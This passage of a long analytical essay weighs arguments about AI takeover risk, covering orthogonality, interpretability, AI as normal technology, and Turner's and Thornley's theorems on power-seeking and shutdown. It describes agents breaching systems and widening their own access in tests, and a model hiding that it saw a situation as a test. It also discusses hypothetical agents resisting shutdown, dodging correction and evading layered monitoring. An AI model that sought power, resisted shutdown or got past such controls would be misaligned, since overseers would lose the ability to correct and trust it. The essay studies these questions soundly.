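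Pinker seems to have the stronger argument here. To switch from steam to solar power, a machine has to revise its estimate of which method is promising, but it doesn't have to change its goal of producing electricity, let alone develop a desire for freedom. The mathematical systems of 2026 changed their approach many times during a proof, but no one has reported that they abandoned the problem for one they preferred.

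If Deutsch is right, though, AGI would not be safe by default. He says that using an AGI as a tool would be slavery, and that if AI ever brings doom, the most likely cause would be a slave revolt. He proposes giving AGIs rights and an upbringing, and admitting them to what Popper called traditions of criticism, in which people correct their mistakes through argument. He says this works well for people, estimating that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society.

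That estimate implies about eighty such people in a world of eight billion, each acting separately and opposed by everyone else. But people can copy software, and a million copies of one AGI would share whatever went wrong in its upbringing. If one was dangerous, the others probably would be too. And a person whom others can reason with may still disagree with them, just as human rulers have often understood an argument and not been moved by it.

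### Müller and Cannon on reflection

Another route to safety starts from the meaning of "intelligence". The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the classic argument for existential risk of using the word in two senses. (This is Vincent Müller; the biologist who argued with Boudry is Viktor Müller.) They set the argument out as follows:

- Premise 1: AI may well become superintelligent, and people could not then control it.
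- Premise 2: A system of any intelligence, high or low, can have any goals.
- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI is an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if "intelligence" is read in the right sense for each. The first premise is about a machine with general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow from them.

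They argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout doesn't fix the problem. People have general intelligence, and they reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a waste of a life. If a superintelligent machine has everything people have and more, it should be able to do the same, so its intelligence would affect its goals. Suppose instead that the machine has only instrumental intelligence. A Go program already has that to a superhuman degree, and it threatens nobody because it only evaluates moves on the board.

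To become dangerous, a Go-playing program would have to look beyond the game and realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think this couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win a war. They say the classic argument depends on a machine that thinks like the general about everything except its own final goal.

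Müller and Cannon consider two replies. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for reflection to discover. But then the risk is a risk only by the standards of people who prefer humanity to survive, and those who warn of it should admit this. The second is that a machine might see what is right and not be moved to do it. They accept that this is possible but want an argument for it.

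Müller and Cannon are right that planning across the whole world requires something broader than skill at Go, but their conclusion is too strong. The classic argument needs only some generally intelligent machines to have goals that are bad for people, not every level of general intelligence to be compatible with every goal. Many generally intelligent humans have had such goals. Many of them reflected on what they were doing, and some became more committed afterward. Reflection could protect humanity only if it reliably led to goals that people can live with. Müller and Cannon mention that a superintelligent being might find arguments that humanity's extinction is ethically best, although they don't hold that view.

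Being able to think about a goal is also different from having a reason to change it. The pi calculator could understand that world domination causes suffering, but it would revise its goal only if it also had some motivation to avoid suffering. People usually have such a motivation, because evolution and upbringing left them with many competing desires. Whether an AI model has one depends on its training.

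### How much anybody understands of a trained model

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from the lack of a theory. They think that if training produced a superintelligent machine, nobody could predict what it would want. In their book they say that developers grow AI systems, as a farmer grows a crop, rather than design them as an engineer designs a bridge. Evolution also produced intelligence without a theory, and although it selected for reproduction, it produced creatures that use contraception. Russell has told audiences that he asked Microsoft researchers who had studied GPT-4 whether it had goals of its own, and that they had no idea.

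How far this applies today depends on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei recalls that for decades most people in the field thought neural networks were inscrutable. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team had largely turned to work that might help with safety within 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is gloomier, arguing that more than a decade of research gives little reason to expect practical benefits from a detailed understanding of mechanisms.

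Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Developers increasingly need to find out why a model has misbehaved, and reading what it writes may catch fewer problems than before. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Partial methods have made progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity, which at any moment is a long list of numbers, into English. One copy of the model describes the numbers in words, and a second copy reconstructs them from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release,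 the method picked up cases in which Claude had treated a situation as a test without saying so. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and the researchers had to check their findings by other means. Lindsey's team already bases monitoring tools on this kind of translation but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Some researchers think the early pessimism came from poor tools. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of the neurons (small units of the network) in a language model with 32 billion weights have one main job, and only 2–4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used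 single neurons to help find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. They also found that most methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

If Cammarata's figures hold up, models are much less opaque than they were. But a list of what each neuron responds to only helps an investigator follow what a model is doing. The investigator can't use it to predict what the model would do in an untested situation. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that developers can't yet determine a model's goals from its weights or predict them from a theory.

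Being unable to predict an AI's goals is not, by itself, a reason to think they will be bad. Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that most of the goals training might produce would be dangerous in a very capable system, and that claim depends on instrumental convergence and on how training works. Developers can also learn without a theory by watching how a model behaves, as steam engineers did with their engines. Boilers exploded so often on American steamboats that Congress passed safety laws in 1838 and 1852, and boilers gradually became safer, partly because people survived each explosion and could investigate it. Building without a theory is most dangerous when the first big failure might leave nobody to learn from it.

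### Danger without general intelligence

Both the critics and those they criticise tend to assume that the danger begins when machines become generally intelligent, but Müller and Cannon warn that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage without superintelligence if people design or use it badly. The technical plateau of Cappelen and colleagues must also exclude AI that could help terrorists destroy humanity, which requires much less than general intelligence in Deutsch's sense. In 2026, models that Deutsch would not call generally intelligent broke into real companies' systems during tests.

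None of the abilities in Carlsmith's argument, such as hacking and persuasion, requires a machine to choose its own motives or think as people do. A system might outperform people at all of them and still be a poor model of a human mind. LeCun meant to be reassuring when he remarked that a virus can kill a person without being clever, but a limited machine could do the same.

A machine needs general intelligence more for keeping power than for doing damage. People who lose control of a system will change their tactics, cut off its electricity, and try things nobody has tried before. A machine acting alone would need to cope with all of this, so doubts about whether present methods can produce general intelligence are a good reason to doubt that it could keep power. It would need less generality if it worked with a government or a terrorist group, because the group could deal with the surprises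 itself and use the machine only for skills the group lacks.

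## The case that danger depends on the power people hand over

However clever a machine is, it can act only through the accounts, money, equipment and people it can direct. Several writers therefore think the danger lies mainly in the access people give AI systems. They accept that AI will keep improving, but think people can still control it by choosing what to connect it to and disconnecting it when something goes wrong.

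The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but through people and institutions that took time to adapt. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025).

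### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps: AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and then people lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. They accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they don't think power has to grow with them.

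People adopt technology slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess within hours because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle of driving and learning, but each round puts people on real roads at risk, and the process has taken more than two decades. Adoption can also be slow for reasons other than safety. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show benefits in productivity statistics because factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI system will have to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions.

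*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, objects that AI is better compared to smartphones and social media, which spread within years. It adds that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has written about 90% of its own code. This matters because hospitals, banks and power companies run on software. A hospital that would never let an AI system prescribe drugs may still let one maintain the program that stores the prescriptions.

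The other reason for optimism is that people can control a system without first making it perfectly aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow methods from engineering and computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, for example, each program gets only the access its job requires. Fail-safes put a system into a harmless state when something breaks, and monitoring lets people notice bad behaviour and stop it. Banks similarly limit what one clerk can pay out and check the books afterwards, so they don't have to rely on every clerk being honest.

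Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000. If limits on its access block nine in ten of those attempts, and monitoring stops nine in ten of the rest, one task in 100,000 does harm. A company that runs a million tasks a day would still have ten harmful ones, so it also has to limit the damage a single task can do. Multiplying the rates this way treats the two defences as independent, which is reasonable if the attempts are blunders but too optimistic if the system looks for a way past both.

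### One model in three jobs

An insurance company could use the same model as a chat assistant, a coding agent and a manager of other agents. The weights are the same in all three roles, so any difference in danger must come from how the company uses the model.

In the first job, an employee asks why the nightly backup takes six hours, and the model suggests some commands. One of them would delete the backups, but nothing happens unless the employee runs it, so the model can do harm only by misleading someone.

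The company then gives the model a login to its servers and tells it to finish the backup in under an hour. A bad command can now delete data immediately. As an agent, the model is also somewhat more able than it was as a chatbot, because it can run a command, read the error message and try again. Its goal still comes from the company, but it pursues that goal for longer and meets obstacles. If the server rejects a command because the login lacks permission, the agent has an instrumental reason to look for a login with more permissions, and a programmer may have left one in an old file.

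Finally, the company puts the model in charge of 200 agents and tells it to keep all the computer systems running as cheaply as possible. If each agent takes 300 actions a day, the total is 60,000. An engineer who checks one action a minute for eight hours gets through 480, or 0.8% of them, so the engineer will mostly read the model's summaries. The model also writes the agents' instructions, so if it misunderstands what the company wants, it can pass the mistake on to all 200.

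| | Chat assistant | Coding agent with a login | Manager of 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can write code but not test it | Can test its work and correct it | Can work on 200 problems at once |
| Motive | To answer one question | To finish one task, which gives it reasons to get round obstacles | To pursue a goal with no end point, so a shutdown always interrupts something |
| Opportunity | Needs a person to act on its advice | Can change or delete whatever the login allows | Can use every agent's access, while people see few of the actions |

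The first change of job mainly increases the model's opportunity. The second increases it further and also makes the motive more worrying, though nobody has retrained the model. This supports the view that danger depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The company could make the coding agent much safer by giving it a login that can edit only the backup script and expires overnight. Restricting the manager is harder, because the company wanted a manager so that people would have less to approve.

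### Whether intelligence is enough

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questions whether greater intelligence would let a machine overpower humanity. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), she compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's accumulated knowledge and from institutions, such as banks, that help strangers work together.

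A machine twice as clever as any person could therefore buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else uses, but its technology would not be twice as good. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician.

Intelligence doesn't reliably bring power within a society either. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. A person's influence also depends on whether others employ, trust and listen to them. People could deny AI systems much of this, as well as wages, property and the vote. A system could then earn a fortune for its owners without getting richer itself.

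One objection is that humans are too alike in ability for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace answers that the best and worst chess players differ by about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. But a gap of 2,000 points means the weaker player almost never wins, so chess is also an example of how decisive ability can be when both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks is much easier to beat. Grace's argument therefore works best if people can limit the power an AI system has.

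Grace, like Narayanan and Kapoor, also says that AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. Chess is again a difficult case for this argument because, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, human partners stopped improving the play of the best programs around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can hardly improve on a chess program, but attribute this to the machine's speed, which they think matters in few other areas. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

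The critique cites evidence against both predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting, and projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human opponents in one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the listener. Winning a debate is much easier than persuading people to harm themselves, so the experiment doesn't refute the prediction about persuasion, but the prediction about forecasting looks doubtful. Comparing AI with people who use AI also assumes that those people have AI systems they can trust. If every good system shares the same fault, people may have to rely on weaker ones.

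Grace's argument is more reassuring about one machine than about many. She says that all AI systems together probably couldn't take over the world if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. Developers can copy a trained model onto as many computers as they can afford, and the copies need no sleep. In his introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes future AIs that "swamp humans in population size and cognitive power". That many AI systems could have the division of labour and shared knowledge that made Bob more powerful than Alice.

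The effort needed to take power also matters. Grace would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help her find it, but the effort would far outweigh the benefit. She thinks the same is true of nearly all human goals, and that those who expect AI to be different need to show how much easier a takeover would be for a machine. That depends partly on what people have already handed over. Seizing a company's computers would be a huge project for the chat assistant, whereas the manager of 200 agents already runs those computers.

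### Corporations and states

Grace also rewrites the standard argument for existential risk with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them goals that fully match what is good for people. They can do things no individual can, and they seek money and influence. By the same reasoning, they would take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations do cause serious harm, but few people expect them to end humanity, so the argument must be missing something.

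She expects the reply that corporations are different because they are made up of people, who can restrain them, or because they aren't clever or consistent enough. If so, she says, the argument about AI has to include that difference as a premise. Her point is fair, but people who fear AI can easily add the premise.

The most important difference is probably that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist, and governments depend on people in the same way. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 people and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 go along is about 12%. Twenty copies of one model that receive the same order will tend to make the same decision, so the chance that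 they all go along could be close to 90%. Copying can also help if developers have trained the model well, because then every copy may refuse.

Corporations also act slowly, because their staff hold meetings, wait for approval and go home at night. This gives regulators and rivals time to react. A group of AI agents can share a new plan within seconds and carry it out while the people responsible for them are asleep.

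Aleksandr Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, makes a similar comparison with states in reply to Geoffrey Hinton's warning that there are hardly any examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis argues that people already exert some control over nation states, which have more knowledge and skill than any individual. But he thinks small groups manage this only by getting a similarly powerful body to apply rewards and penalties. For example, one state may impose sanctions on another, and the European Union can pass laws against misinformation on social media. He accepts that these methods don't always work.

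Bowkis infers that people might control advanced AI systems by setting equally capable ones against them. In a method called debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and each gains by exposing the other's errors. This works only if refuting a lie is easier than deceiving the judge, and Bowkis warns that people may not be able to judge a debate between very powerful systems. The two models would also need different faults. Unlike two states, which usually have different rulers and interests, two copies of a model might miss the same lie.

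His account also leaves out the control people have over a state because they pay its taxes, serve in its army and can go on strike. AI systems depend on people too, to build the chips and keep the power stations running. People would lose this source of control as machines took over those jobs, which is another reason to watch what people hand over.

### Why firms might grant access too soon

Narayanan and Kapoor expected commercial interest to restrain companies, because poorly controlled AI would be "too error prone to make business sense". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues in response that AI developers are racing each other, and a company may tolerate errors if that helps it move faster. Concern for safety can add to the pressure, since many people at these companies believe that the best way to prevent a catastrophe is to build a well-aligned superintelligence first. *Existential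 and/or Normal Technology* likewise predicts that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will speed up adoption.

Customers are also impatient. The critique notes that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes", and that many people let AI systems answer their email unsupervised. These examples count against the expectation that people will give AI systems access only after a long record of reliability, though the Pentagon's request doesn't show how much authority officers would give a model.

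A company can also make money from a system that is dangerous to everyone else. Suppose a firm would gain $100 million by releasing an agent a year early, and there is a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the firm $500 million and other people $10 billion. If the firm has to pay only for its own losses, its expected cost is $25 million, so it should expect to profit from an early release. If it also has to compensate everyone else, its expected cost is $525 million, and it would do better to wait.

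Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that companies should be liable for what their AI agents do. Liability would help with smaller accidents, but a firm can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after an existential catastrophe. Liability would also do little to slow a government that wants an AI system for its army.

Human choice complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of probability. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI risk is more like the risk of nuclear war, because it depends on billions of future decisions about how to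 use the technology. This should persuade anyone who thinks the danger depends on what people hand over, because even if research established how a model behaves, it couldn't establish in advance what a hurried company would connect it to.

### Access that nobody granted

People can withhold power from a capable system only if it can't get access for itself. An agent that is good at hacking can use a flaw in someone's software to get in without a password. In the break-ins of 2026, agents being tested gained access that nobody had given them.

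*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026), by the policy researcher Ranjit Singh, partly explains how this happens. Developers train agents to persist through difficult tasks and give them considerable freedom in how to do the work, which Singh and his colleague Samir Passi call "delegated discretion". OpenAI's agents used that freedom to widen their own access. Singh objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues add that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up helping the company defend itself.

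Both are right that the company is responsible. But a company can be fully to blame for a breach without having chosen to give its agents the access they gained. The same would be true of the insurance company if its coding agent used the login it found in an old file. A careless company leaves openings, but an agent needs enough skill to find and use them, so more capable agents will find openings that weaker ones miss.

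Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the incidents in September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They regard the incidents mainly as security failures, and say that known control methods would have prevented the most famous one. They also think companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. But they don't consider control solved, and they expect it to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in better methods and reorganise so that their staff use them.

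They also list what they got wrong. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test a model, before customers have it. They underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others. And they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The last mistake weakens their original case most, because a plan to limit what AI systems can reach depends on the companies that set the limits.

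Kapoor and Narayanan still think events support their expectation that problems will emerge gradually. The behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. That is an advantage over a first failure that nobody survives, but it will last only as long as people can catch agents before they are able to do serious harm. Improvements that make an agent better at breaking into systems could also make it better at hiding its traces.

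In July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) had already said that the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called for society's resilience to become central to managing AI risks, with alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences. For example, an insurance company that stores backups where none of its agents can reach them can recover even if both the model and the limits on its access fail.

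## Does the usefulness of power show that AI agents would seize it?

Limits on an agent's access have to be much stronger if the agent tries to get past them. Bostrom's thesis suggests that capable agents often will, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. Most critics accept that power would be useful to an AI agent, but deny that this is enough to predict that the agent would take power from people.

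### Wanting money without robbing a bank

Thorstad, a philosopher, separates three claims that the classic argument tends to run together:

- Goal realisation: power would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

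Bostrom moves within one sentence from the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals to the claim that they would pursue it, but only pursuing it in catastrophic ways would justify fearing a takeover. Thorstad uses money to illustrate the gaps between these claims. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even fewer people want to rule the world than to rob a bank, and he thinks most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

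The argument needs a premise about everything else the agent values to get from goal realisation to goal pursuit, because an agent acts on all its goals together, and power may help with one and damage another. Getting from goal pursuit to catastrophic goal pursuit takes a further premise about how much power the agent would seek. An agent might want more computing time, and even take some without permission, but have no use for control over humanity or think the drawbacks too great.

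A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much these premises matter. Suppose an agent could try to seize control of something that people run. Compared with carrying on as before, success would be worth 10 to the agent's own projects, and failure would cost it 5. The agent also gives some weight *h* to what people would lose if it succeeded. If its chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worthwhile only if

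*p* × (10 − *h*) > (1 − *p*) × 5

An agent that gives no weight to people's losses will try to seize control whenever its chance of success is above one in three. If *h* is 8, the chance has to be above 71%. If *h* is 10 or more, the agent never tries, even if success is certain. Control would be equally useful to all these agents' projects, so we can't predict from its usefulness alone which of them will try to seize it.

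Someone who fears AI can ask why a machine would share the values that stop Thorstad from robbing the bank. The question is fair, but it makes the conclusion depend on what the machine values, and much of the classic argument's appeal was that it seemed to work whatever those values were. Cappelen and colleagues take the danger seriously, but they are sympathetic to a similar objection. They accept that AI systems might want power but not strongly enough to seek humanity's extinction.

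### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In the well-known paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. They wanted to find out whether people fear power-seeking machines only because they treat machines like people. They describe an agent's world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They keep the world fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

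In a simple model, an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch leads to permanent shutdown, and the right branch leads to a choice of *n* other permanent outcomes. The agent cares only about which outcome it ends up in and has no separate desire to survive. If the values of the outcomes are drawn at random from the same range, all *n* + 1 outcomes are equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 50% when *n* is 1, 75% when *n* is 3 and 99% when *n* is 99.

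The theorem itself doesn't require random draws. Suppose there are two doors, and the three outcomes have the values 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and an outcome behind one of the doors has the highest value in the other four. The same holds for any three different numbers. In general, if a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the value of shutdown with that of an outcome on the right produces one that favours going right. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements of this kind when they say that "most" reward functions favour an action.

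They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and *V*\* is the greatest total reward it can expect from that state onwards. E means the average over many reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5. A state where the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 0.67, because the better of two random rewards is higher on average than a single one.

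The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but assigning rewards arbitrarily instead of using the usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen, whereas a living player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that agents that give enough weight to future rewards would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

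More power isn't always better, even in this model. Suppose a crossroads leads to three permanent outcomes, while a side road leads more directly to two of them. The crossroads has more power, 0.75 against 0.67, but the side road leads to the best outcome two-thirds of the time, so an agent that knows which outcome it wants will usually take the side road. Turner and colleagues include a case like this to show that their theorem isn't true by definition.

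### Trained goals are not random draws

The probability *n*/(*n* + 1) is correct if nothing favours one assignment of values over another, but developers try to favour some. Suppose training has a 95% chance of making an agent value shutdown most when its operators request it, and otherwise leaves its values random. With 99 doors, the agent then goes right about 5% of the time instead of 99%. With nine doors the figure is 4.5%, so the number of doors barely matters. The prediction depends almost entirely on how often training succeeds. The 95% here is invented, and nobody knows the true rate.

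Thorstad makes the same point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. He doesn't think he could easily have had these values the other way round, given how people learn right from wrong. Suppose he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500. Three of his four options are then crimes, so if someone shuffled his values at random, a crime would have the highest value 75% of the time. But the extra options don't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

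Turner and colleagues acknowledged that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as a statement of an agent's goal. In his view, reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and the network need not end up pursuing reward. If he is right, counting reward functions is not a way to count the goals that training might produce.

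Two later theorems were meant to bring the mathematics closer to real systems. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. They considered a range of decision-makers, including some that learn from their environment, and found that many are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. They proved that retargetability is enough to produce tendencies to seek power. This answers the objection that no real system is optimal, but it leaves the objection that developers don't choose their targets at random.

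Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the model to include training in 2023. They assumed that an agent learns a reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in every state it visited in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. Training then places no limits on the values of states the agent hasn't visited. The counting argument therefore applies again in a new situation, and as the number of lasting alternatives to shutdown grows, the agent becomes ever less likely to accept being turned off.

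In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the assumption that everything compatible with past training is equally likely. He argues that someone who has learned not to steal goats and garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended pet albino snake either, even if they have never seen one before. He points to evidence that language models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though not perfectly. This is a strong objection to the assumption, but it doesn't show that models learn the right lesson about being switched off. Thorstad agrees with the suggestion that training should include more shutdown requests.

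He uses his "Dreamland" example to challenge the counting of outcomes itself. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with many harmless ones, such as counting different flocks of sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. If 991 of the 1,000 final outcomes are in Dreamland, an agent with random values will have its preferred outcome there 99.1% of the time. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, designers could make almost any agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if an intelligent agent would see that counting sheep forever is much like being switched off, the number of outcomes on each branch is a poor guide to what it will do.

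Dreamland shows that the result depends on how the person building the model divides the world into outcomes. It is a weaker objection to the older, informal argument, which is about what would serve a particular goal and doesn't involve counting outcomes. A machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi would find every flock of sheep as useless as shutdown, and would still do better by staying on.

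Thorstad also objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, not disempowering humanity. An agent has more power in Turner's sense when it is better placed to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales. This objection is a good reply to anyone who takes the theorem as proof that AI would end human control everywhere. It is less reassuring about a single system, because if people can't switch off a harmful agent, they have already lost control of it.

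### Thornley's shutdown button

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley published a theorem about shutdown that doesn't rely on counting goals. In Thorstad's restatement, an agent has a shutdown button that somebody may press. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley proved that the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects after a press.

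Suppose the button has a 10% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, a 1% chance if the agent interferes, and a 100% chance if the agent presses it itself. The agent assigns a value of 10 to staying on.

| Value of being off | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.40 | 9.94 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 10.20 | 10.02 | 12.00 |

Leaving the button alone is never the single best choice in either row. It ties with the alternatives only if the agent values being on and being off exactly equally, which would be hard for designers to ensure in every situation.

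The theorem depends on six assumptions, five of which are fairly familiar requirements of consistent choice:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting what it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if some probability moves between results that it likes equally.
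- It plans by predicting its own later choices and deciding in the light of them.

Philosophers have challenged several of these assumptions, but Thorstad accepts them for the sake of argument. He concentrates on the remaining one, that the agent cares only about the results and not about whether it has tampered with the button. This assumption rules out the penalty for tampering that would keep Russell's coffee robot away from its off-switch.

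Thornley's theorem describes what an agent would do about the shutdown button before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad argues that for preventing catastrophes, what the agent prefers after people have asked matters more. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it picks up on a walk than not eat it, but once told to drop it, prefers to drop it and does.

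A request could change an agent's decision by giving it new information, as it would for Russell's robot, which is uncertain about human preferences. Suppose the agent values ordinary operation at 10, being off at 4, and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it thinks staying on has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, it values staying on at about 9. An urgent request from its operators might raise that estimate to 2%. Staying on is then worth about −10, so the agent does better to shut down, even if it is indifferent to tampering in itself.

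An agent might also care about the shutdown request for its own sake. It could have no objection to touching the button in general but dislike touching it after someone has told it to shut down. Thornley's assumption about tampering would then be false after such a request.

Both replies assume that the agent cares somewhat about people. A desperate request gives the pi calculator no evidence that fewer digits would be better, and it loses nothing by disobeying. Thorstad accepts that someone could defend the theorem by assuming that agents will care little about human preferences, but he wants an argument for that assumption. Thornley does argue that it would be hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad thinks that such disobedience is still far from causing an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning, just as his dog sometimes disobeys him but won't eat him.

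However, the dog example leaves open the possibility that an agent would try to stop its operators from making a request it would obey. A dog that knows it will obey when called, but wants to finish eating first, has a reason to run out of earshot. An agent worried about catastrophes would want to hear the request if it mattered only as information, but an agent that merely dislikes disobeying might prefer never to receive it. Thorstad's definition of the problem requires that agents not prevent shutdown requests, so under his solution agents must care about being open to correction before the request comes as well as afterwards.

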